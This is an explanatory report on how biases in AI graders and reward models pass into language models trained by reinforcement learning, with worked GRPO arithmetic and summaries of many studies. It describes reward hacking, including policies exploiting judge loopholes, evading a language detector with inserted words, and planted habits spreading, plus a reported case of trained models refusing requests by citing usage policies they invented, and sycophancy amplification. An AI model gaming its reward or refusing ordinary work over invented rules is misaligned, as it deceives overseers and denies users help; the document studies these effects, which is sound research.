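# How AI grader biases reshape the reasoning style of trained models

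## How does an AI grader's score train a model?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is updated so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known result, which makes it a verifiable reward. For many others, a second AI model, called an AI grader, scores the answer. Its scores can reflect biases that have little to do with quality. Some graders score a long answer above a short one with the same content, or a confident answer above a hedged one. Training on those scores can pass the biases to the policy. On reasoning tasks, this may change how long the policy works, how sure it sounds, and what sort of derivation it tries first.

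The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used both sources of reward to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a marked place where a program could find it, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. AI graders scored the responses to other requests. DeepSeek did not use these graders on the reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, where a policy raises the grader's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Even on the general tasks, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

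A program can check that an answer is 42, but it has much more trouble grading a prose proof, medical advice or an explanation of why a method works, because good answers to these can take many forms and there is no single string to match. Developers therefore use AI graders for such tasks, which makes the reward easier to obtain but less reliable.

### One update, from prompt to policy

Many experiments with AI graders use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO simplifies an earlier method that trains an extra model to estimate how well an answer should score. It drops that model and compares the policy's answers with one another instead.

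Take the prompt "Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational." The policy writes eight proofs, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. Each proof is a rollout. A grader gives each one a score from 0 to 9, and the training program subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. With these invented scores, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2:

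| Rollout | Score | Minus the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |

The advantage, in the last column, sets the direction and size of the update. It makes rollouts 2, 4 and 6 more likely and the other five less likely. The update depends only on score differences within the group. Adding one point to every proof's score would not change it, and giving all eight the same score would produce no update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

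GRPO also gives every token (a word or part of one) in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed. *FIPO* (2026) sets out to correct this. In rollout 2, the decisive step gets +1.5, and so do the opening pleasantry and the sentence that repeats the previous one. Training can therefore reinforce stylistic habits that did not help earn the score.

Two brakes limit the update. The first compares each token's new probability with the one it had when the policy wrote the rollout, and gives no further credit once the change passes a set limit, often 20 or 30 percent. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. In full, the policy trains towards

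expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

In practice, the penalty for diverging from the reference policy is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Under its formula, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference policy has a divergence of about 0.19, so the penalty is less than 0.01, compared with an advantage of 1.5 for a good rollout. This comparison somewhat overstates the reward's relative influence, because advantages of opposite sign partly cancel while the penalty always pulls toward the reference policy. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty was then measured from a model that had already changed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set β to zero after seeing no gain from the penalty.

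### The kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues had their judge score one answer at a time from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge put 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8, the reward was 7.4, so even a preference too slight to change the printed score affected the policy's training.

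A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly used single scores because comparing pairs takes more compute. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders. Repeating a comparison can turn the judge's verdicts into a graded reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge chose between two debating models eight times, and a model with six of the eight votes received a reward of 0.75.

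Some judges work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for the prompt. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave the judge the whole list and asked for a single number. The judge in *AutoRubric* (2025) instead checks the reasoning against each item separately, and the reward is the fraction of items satisfied, which leaves less room for an overall impression. Different judges can produce different trained models even when they use the same rubrics. *Judging the Judges* trained the same small model under five different judges, with the prompts and rubrics unchanged. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339, against 0.257 before training. One of the five judges also marked that test, which makes that comparison less reliable, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, also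 varied, from 0.345 to 0.406. Changing only the judge changed the trained model, though these scores can't show which of the judge's traits were responsible.

Reward models return a score without a written verdict. Developers train them on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, often by another AI model. DeepSeek built its helpfulness grader from 66,000 such pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset. It took both measures to try to keep known biases out of the grader before using it to train other models.

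All of these can score a solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tested, a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores for its own step and all later steps. Different parts of a rollout therefore receive different credit, though this arrangement has its own failures.

### What the grader gets to read

Many current models produce a rollout in two parts. The first is the reasoning trace, which is the working that the model writes before its final response, including false starts. The second is the written solution, which is the derivation or explanation that the model presents as its response. A step is one piece of either part, such as a line of algebra or a single inference.

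LLM judges and reward models usually receive only the written solution. DeepSeek's helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, and the debate experiment also kept the reasoning trace private. DeepSeek's safety grader, however, read both the trace and the summary. Process reward models need the reasoning steps, and a judge like *AutoRubric*'s reads the course of the reasoning. Some policies, such as those of Liu, Yu and colleagues, write their responses directly, without a separate trace.

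The update still affects a trace that is hidden from the grader. Every token of the rollout shares one advantage, so when a solution scores well, the trace before it also becomes more likely. The pressure is indirect, because the grader can't respond to a phrase it never receives, but whatever in the trace tends to lead to well-scored solutions will become more common. The trace also isn't always kept hidden in practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the trace of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in around 8 percent of training episodes.

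### Testing a grader for bias

A grader bias is a systematic preference for some feature of an answer that persists among answers of equal quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape. Let T be an edit that preserves the facts and the logic of an answer x, and let s be the judge's score. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E stands for the average. The average matters because a judge may give the same text a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. That is noise, whereas a bias moves the scores in a consistent direction.

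The definition also gives us a test, called the paired edit. Rollout 4 in the table scored 6. Suppose we restate each of its steps in a second sentence that adds nothing, then submit the longer proof to the same judge. If the score rises to 7, and the same happens over hundreds of proofs, the judge favours length.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a small Qwen model judging which of two answers was better. A second model padded the worse answer. The judge's consistency, or how steady its verdicts stayed, was 88 percent on reasoning problems but only 59 percent on difficult chat questions. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, consistency rose to 95 percent on the reasoning problems and 72 percent on the chat questions. Swapping the order of the two answers is an even cleaner edit because it doesn't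 change their wording. On reasoning problems, consistency under the swap was 76 percent without written reasoning and 96 percent with it.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether a suspected feature affects a reward model's scores by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The edits leave existing errors in place as far as possible. If both scores move as predicted, this is stronger evidence than either edit alone would provide.

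The weakness of this method is that an edit can change more than the intended feature. A model asked to lengthen a proof may also make it clearer, in which case the proof deserves a higher score. Models also react to harmless rewording of any kind, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compares an edit's effect with that of a plain paraphrase. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds a comparison with human preferences on 100 edited pairs for each feature, because a grader that favors a feature about as much as readers do is hardly miscalibrated. The method can't isolate some preferences, such as one for conventional derivations, because replacing a conventional derivation with an unusual one changes the content itself.

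### Why a biased grader need not produce a biased policy

A paired edit tests only the grader. In the example, a researcher wrote the padded proof, but during training the policy has to produce such a proof itself, because the reward can only select among answers the policy already gives.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a judge's errors can go unexploited when the policy rarely produces the answers the judge wrongly accepts. One of their judges accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63 percent of mathematics problems. Yet the policy, a small Qwen model, produced any of 14 such absurd patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and without help it never exploited a judge within 300 steps. The researchers then planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. They predicted the outcome from a quantity they call exposure: the number of responses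 per step, times the rate at which the policy produces the pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. At 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears 1 percent of the time and is accepted 60 percent of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

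For a pattern to spread, the judge must also accept it at a rate well above that for the policy's outputs overall. One pattern that the judge passed 30 percent of the time did not spread, because the judge already passed 26 percent of the policy's outputs. Every takeover happened on hard problems, where rewards are scarce. By the table's arithmetic, the only accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about +2.6, while each of six accepted answers gets about +0.6.

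A lone brace is an extreme case. Any eight proofs will differ somewhat in length and tone, so a preference for length can affect training from the first update. The obstacle that Lyu and colleagues describe should therefore be much smaller for ordinary features of style, though it doesn't disappear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added artificial preferences to a judge in eight training settings. In two of them, the policy never adopted the preference, probably because it so rarely wrote that way.

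What a policy learns may also not generalize far beyond the training questions. In 814 training runs on factual questions, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that when a grader rewarded a particular wrong answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that one question. Preferences about form generalized more. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs.

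Standard tests of judges are a poor guide to how well those judges train models. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned judges to imitate a stronger judge, some with written reasoning and some without, and the two kinds performed fairly similarly on a fixed set of answers. But models trained by the judges without reasoning earned ever higher rewards from those judges while getting low scores from the stronger one. Models trained by the reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and the stronger one, but they did so by refusing requests and citing usage policies they had made up.

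To show that a grader's bias changed a model's style, an experiment has to train policies from the same starting point under graders that differ only in that bias. Comparing one policy before and after training isn't enough, because its style can change for reasons unrelated to the grader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, wrote steadily longer reasoning traces as training went on, even though programmed rules, not an AI grader, supplied all of its rewards.

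## How does a slight preference in the grader become a habit of the model?

A grader that only slightly prefers longer answers can train a policy to write much longer ones. How much longer depends on β, the weight of the drift penalty, and on how closely length and score vary together among the policy's own answers. A formula connecting these quantities follows in a few lines from the policy's training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

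### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Let y stand for a possible answer, r(y) for its reward and π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy writes it. Suppose also that training could set the probability of every answer freely, which no real network allows. The policy that does best on the objective is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective shows why nothing beats π*. For any policy π, the expected reward minus the penalty equals

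β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second term lowers the total unless π is π*, because a KL divergence is zero between identical policies and positive otherwise.

Training towards this optimum reweights answers that the reference policy already gives. If one answer scores β higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

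Now let g(y) be any measurable feature of an answer. It could be the length in tokens, or a 1 for answers that end with a summary and a 0 for the rest. Under π*, the average of g is the reference policy's average with each answer weighted by exp(r/β)/Z. Subtracting the unweighted average gives the central result:

change in the average of g = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / E_ref[exp(r/β)].

E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers, so the denominator is Z again. Cov_ref is the covariance over the same answers. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights, negative if they tend to have smaller ones, and zero if the two are unrelated. When rewards are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the result simplifies to

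change in the average of g ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result to explain why preference training can make models more inclined to agree with a user's mistakes. In that paper, β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a large β means strong optimization there but weak optimization here. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses r/β, as this report does, and points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two graders can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies, because one spreads its scores more widely.

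### A length bonus, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy's answers to a prompt average 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200. The grader adds 0.05 points for every 100 tokens. The rest of the score reflects quality, which varies independently of length with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

An answer one standard deviation longer than average earns an extra 0.1 points, so length contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the reward, while quality contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Length therefore explains only 10 percent of the variance, and someone auditing the grader could easily dismiss it.

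The covariance of length and reward is the variance of length times the bonus per token, or 40,000 × 0.0005 = 20. Dividing by β gives 200, so the mean length rises from 1,000 to 1,200 tokens. This approximation is generally unreliable when rewards aren't small compared with β, as in this example. But it is exact if length follows a normal distribution, because exponential weighting shifts a normal curve without changing its width. In that case, an answer of average length after training is longer than 84 percent of the answers from before.

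Quality improves as well. If it is also normally distributed, it rises by 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 points, or three standard deviations, while length rises by one standard deviation. Nine-tenths of the gain in score comes from better quality and the rest from extra length, but the reward curve shows only the sum.

The result describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Real runs stop earlier, and a network can't adjust each answer separately. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change, and which of two features will change more, better than it predicts the number of tokens.

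### What a feature needs in order to spread

A grader's preference can reinforce a feature only if the feature varies among the policy's own rollouts. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance with the grader's score contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the feature. This factor is largest when p is one half and is zero when every answer has the feature or none does.

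Suppose a grader gives 0.05 extra points for a closing summary, even though summaries are unrelated to quality. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a summary by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. If half of the answers had a summary before training, the share rises to 62 percent. If 1 percent did, it rises only to 1.6 percent, and if none did, it stays at zero. Low starting rates like these kept the policy of Lyu and colleagues from finding most of its judge's errors. But rarity offers little protection when β is small. With β at 0.01, the odds grow 148-fold, and the share of answers with a summary rises from 1 percent to 60 percent.

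The variation that matters is in what the model writes, which may differ from what its training examples contain. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Certified Amplification*, trained a small Qwen model with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The model sometimes wrote Python code and a supposed output without running the code. The researchers deleted every such code block from the imitation examples, yet the trained model still wrote them on 29 percent of test problems, compared with 9 percent under plain GRPO. Another copy, trained only to imitate a different model's code-free solutions, wrote them on 46 percent. The model had already acquired the habit in pretraining. Chen and colleagues derive a shift of the same covariance form for their method, but it weights examples by the policy's own probabilities, not by a grader's score. Their experiments cover only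 this habit in one model family.

The feature must also correlate with the reward, but the formula doesn't depend on why it does. If careful answers tend to be longer, length will increase even under a perfectly fair grader. A feature that the grader ignores can also spread because it occurs alongside one that the grader favours, which is why penalizing one bias may strengthen another that correlates with it. A loss of quality can also cancel the grader's bonus. If answers with a summary are worse by 0.05 points on average, the two offset each other, and to a first approximation the habit doesn't grow.

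That approximation compares average scores, whereas the exact result uses exponential weights, which favour the highest scores. If answers with a feature score 1 in 2 percent of cases and 0 otherwise, while all other answers score 0.05, the feature lowers the average score from 0.05 to 0.02. With β at 1, training makes the feature slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, the few high-scoring answers gain so much weight that a feature present in half of the answers ends up in more than 99 percent of them. Shapira and colleagues show in general that the direction can flip like this. Predictions based only on the average bonus measured by a paired edit may therefore be wrong under strong optimization.

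They also tested whether the measured preference predicts the direction of change. For each factual question in a set where the user suggests a wrong answer, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others. The responses used to measure the preference came from a different model, so the match between preference and outcome wasn't a result of reusing the same responses. The test confirms that selection by a biased score moves behaviour in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show this in a trained model, because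 choosing the best of N answers changes no weights.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Every grader makes mistakes, and the covariance distinguishes harmful, systematic errors from random ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on the answer's quality, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the text. Once quality is fixed, random errors don't covary with length, tone or any other feature, so they don't favour one style over another.

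Random grading errors can hide a slight preference for length within a small group. In the length example, the four longer rollouts in a group of eight exceed the four shorter ones by about 290 tokens on average, which earns them about 0.15 extra points. If the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, they typically shift the gap between the two halves' average scores by about 0.21 points in either direction. Averaged over 100 groups, that shift shrinks to about 0.02 points, but the 0.15-point bonus remains because it favors the longer rollouts in every group.

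For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the effect of random errors has a simple form. If it wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, the expected gap in reward between good and bad shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b.

If a grader wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones, J is 0.7. The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. Under a drift penalty, it also settles closer to the reference model, because multiplying the rewards by 0.7 has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 0.7.

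Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. In one of these studies, by Ang Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions inverted, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30 percent, and in another study, inverting the rewards for just 10 percent of individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, which makes any general threshold doubtful. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has yet developed a theory of how errors that depend on the response affect group-relative training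 such as GRPO.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grading errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can grade exactly, and added chosen errors to the program's verdicts. With moderate random errors, accuracy rose later than with clean rewards but ended at a similar level. They then made the program accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but progress stalled. When it was "python", the model wrote code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6 percent with clean rewards, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python".

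In both cases the model adopted the style of answering that went with the word. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases and found that two quantities predicted the result: how often the phrase appeared at the start, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average by the true reward. Phrases that were rare and went with bad answers tended to disappear, as the covariance would suggest, since the true reward discouraged them. The overall error rate was a poor predictor. When the program accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below, training stalled. When it accepted errors on only one side, the initial error rate was lower, yet the models did worse, presumably because the errors now all pushed in the same direction.

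A systematic error can change style without hurting accuracy much. In another run, the program rejected every correct answer written in English. The accuracy curve showed only that learning was slow at first and then recovered. But the Qwen model had switched to Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, had learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

These errors were artificial, and the underlying reward was a program, but the same distinction applies to an AI grader. Averaging several verdicts from the grader reduces its random error but not its bias. A preference for whichever answer comes first behaves like random error only if the order is shuffled. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a parallel argument about the people who label data for reward models: independent errors fade as labels accumulate, but a lasting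 shift in one direction remains. The paper proposes stress among the raters as the cause, which is still a hypothesis.

### When the rollouts are almost equally good

So far, the size of the length bonus has been fixed relative to β. GRPO changes this because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. In the example, the policy might improve until its answers to the prompt are almost equally good, with the standard deviation in quality falling from 0.3 to 0.05 while the lengths vary as before.

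| | Quality varies widely | Quality almost equal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the length bonus | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Share of reward variance from length | 10% | 80% |
| Advantage of an average-quality rollout that is 200 tokens longer than average | +0.32 | +0.89 |

The grader has not changed, and the extra 200 tokens still earn 0.1 points. Without the division, they would push the policy equally hard in both columns, because the covariance of length and reward is 20 in each. With the division, the push is 2.8 times as strong in the second column. Dividing the rewards by 0.11 instead of 0.32 is equivalent to cutting β to about a third. The effective β is smallest on prompts where the rollouts differ least in quality. These include easy prompts that the policy has mastered, so the grader's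 preferences may matter more late in training than at the start. They can also include hard prompts on which every attempt fails in a similar way.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2026 paper on language models that make recommendations, works out the extreme case, in which seven of eight rewards in a group are equal and one is slightly higher. The higher one receives an advantage of +2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the gap. (The +2.6 given earlier for a lone success differs only because this paper divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance.) A rollout that wins by a thousandth of a point receives the same push as the only correct proof among seven failures. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher, not on the size of the difference.

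*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO that treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO leaves out groups whose answers all have the same reward. That filter suits rewards of 0 and 1, but it would do little against a slight bias in an AI grader that gives fractional scores, because eight such scores will rarely be exactly equal.

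The division also amplifies random errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In the example, that variance falls to an eighth, so the minimum error grows eightfold if the noise stays the same. The noise can still average out over many prompts, but the push towards length accumulates.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without the division, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, everyday requests and a reward model as the grader. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that corrects for length, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a set of creative writing prompts. It made little difference on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.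 The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies tiny, noisy differences between scores. This fits the arithmetic, but the study measured the quality and variety of the answers and did not trace a particular stylistic bias, so the stronger push towards length in the example remains a prediction.

### Reasoning that the grader never reads

The covariance result also applies to a reasoning trace that the grader doesn't see, because training reweights whole rollouts. Write z for the trace and y for the response, and let the reward depend on y alone. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that can follow a given trace yields

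π*(z) = π_ref(z) × E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | z] / Z.

The expression after the multiplication sign is the average weight of the responses that the reference policy writes after trace z. A trace becomes more common if it tends to lead to high-scoring responses, and a feature of the trace spreads if it covaries with this average. Suppose half of the traces begin by listing everything the answer should cover, and the responses after them are longer and score 0.05 higher with a grader that favors length. With β at 0.1, the share of these traces rises from 50 to 62 percent, although the grader never sees them. If the responses scored the same whatever trace came before them, the distribution of traces would not change.

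GRPO does this by giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Irrelevant phrases in the trace therefore receive undeserved credit, but that credit has no consistent direction and averages out like random grader error. Habits that regularly precede good scores are reinforced again and again. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a related theoretical account, which predicts that training encourages thinking where it improves the expected result, even though thinking earns no reward of its own.

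*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) provides direct evidence that scoring only a model's answers can also change its reasoning. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models to write a reasoning trace before answering everyday requests, and a reward model scored only the answer. In one of the Llama models, both the traces and the answers grew longer during training. Another model began to plan differently. Before the reinforcement learning, it often laid out sections and subsections and then followed a checklist. Afterwards, it tended to list the constraints and subtopics first, group them into themes and then plan the details, and it more often went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. A language model identified these differences in planning and then compared the traces on 1,024 prompts.

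The reward model could not have responded to the planning itself, so the change must have come through the answers' scores. The change may not reflect a bias, because the better plans may have produced better answers, and this before-and-after comparison can't rule that out.

A grader's preference may also become a habit by a second route. The same weights produce all of a model's text, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can surface in another. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. They trained the models only in the mode without a trace, and a program checked only the final answer. The largest model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 percent. Its written working also became more like that of the other mode, with expressions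 such as "wait" and "let me check" rising from 1.3 to 13 per response. Experiments with planted biases can test whether scores also pass on traits that have no visible link to the graded text.

Among responses to the same question, those the update favoured resembled the thinking mode more than those it suppressed. The reward never measured this resemblance, but training reinforced it because it covaried with the reward. To see where the training was heading, Zhu and colleagues tripled the change it had made to the model's weights. The model then wrote the marker that ends a block of thinking in 51 percent of its responses, although it had never opened one.

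## What happens when a known bias is planted in the grader?

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases, so it is hard to find two judges that differ in only one. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias in the grader. They then know what the bias is, how much it changes the score and which answers benefit from it.

### A bonus for a chosen habit

Wang and colleagues built a test environment of this kind called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for one chosen feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy receives

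reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature.

The researchers record the score for the answer separately from the bonus, so they can tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

The experiments used four planted preferences, one per training run: for particular words, for kind closing phrases, for a fixed structure and for praise of the answer itself. Each preference was used with both VerInstruct, a set of prompts with precise instructions, and the medical questions of HealthBench. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both judges.

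In six of the eight runs, the policy adopted the planted habit, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. For example, it began using "empower" and related words in its VerInstruct answers and ending its medical answers with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more.

| Task | Planted preference | Step at which the habit took hold | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
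|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None (control) | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Kind closing | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | None (control) | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Kind closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
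| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | Never | – | – |

A habit "took hold" once the average reward exceeded the average rubric score by about 0.1 and the habit appeared in 15 to 30 percent of the answers with the highest rewards. A gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of all answers received the bonus. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds made little difference in most runs, but for the fixed structure the result ranged from step 301 to step 443.

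The last column shows the causal effect of the bonus, measured on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct policies and on HealthBench itself for the others. Every policy trained with a bonus scored lower than its control, which had the same rubric judge but no bonus. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, so all three VerInstruct policies with a planted habit ended up worse than they began, as did the self-praising medical policy. Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers to general requests, did not detect the damage. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 on it, and its control scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test also favors the same habits.

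### Why some habits spread sooner

The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any habit had taken hold. It compares how often the feature appeared in answers with a rubric score above 0.5 and in the rest. A ratio above 1 means the feature tended to accompany good answers. Within each task, the habits took hold in the order of their ratios, with self-praise far behind, as we would expect from the covariance result.

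A habit that is correlated with answer quality can spread even if the grader gives no bonus for it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a policy whose answers containing the word "AI" were systematically better than its other answers. Reward models could then amplify the word's use even if they didn't reward the word itself.

The odds ratio explains only part of the timing. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1 point. In both repeats, the fixed structure on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word preference on HealthBench, yet it took two to four times as long to take hold. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this delay. How often the policy uses a feature at the start should also matter, as it did for Lyu and colleagues, but six dates are too few to separate its effect on timing from the odds ratio's.

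Once a habit was established, it usually spread quickly, with its frequency rising by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The fixed structure was the exception, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the structure in 66 percent of 300 attempts and the other three features in 95 to 100 percent.

A larger bonus didn't help with that difficulty. The structure took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point. The word preference on HealthBench took hold sooner as the bonus grew, at steps 133, 91 and 70. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may dampen the effect of a large bonus, because once the bonus accounts for most of the differences within a group, increasing it barely changes the advantages. If difficulty has the same effect on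 reasoning, a grader's bias toward an elaborate style of argument should spread more slowly than a bias toward a stock phrase.

### Finding the habit in the training logs

Wang and colleagues also used the six runs to test whether an observer could detect a planted habit without being told what it was. Their detector is a language model agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a habit, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the training step when it began.

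The agent raised an alert in all six runs. In five of them, its estimate of when the problem began was off by fewer than 8 steps on average, but for the slow-growing structure it was off by 82. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, also noticed a problem in every run but dated it less accurately. Simpler monitors, which checked 16 training steps one at a time, missed three of the six habits even though they could read the reasoning traces. A single answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks normal, and the pattern is visible only across many answers over time.

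The agent was better at identifying when a habit began than what the habit was. On HealthBench, for example, the habit was ending with a kind closing, but the agent reported padding with "meta-commentary". The evaluation covered only runs in which a habit had formed, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. These habits all leave phrases or templates that a program can count, but a gradual change in how a model argues might not.

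### A preference that the graded text never mentions

A reader can find each of CHERRL's planted features in the answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a grader can also pass on a preference when the text it scores is unrelated to it.

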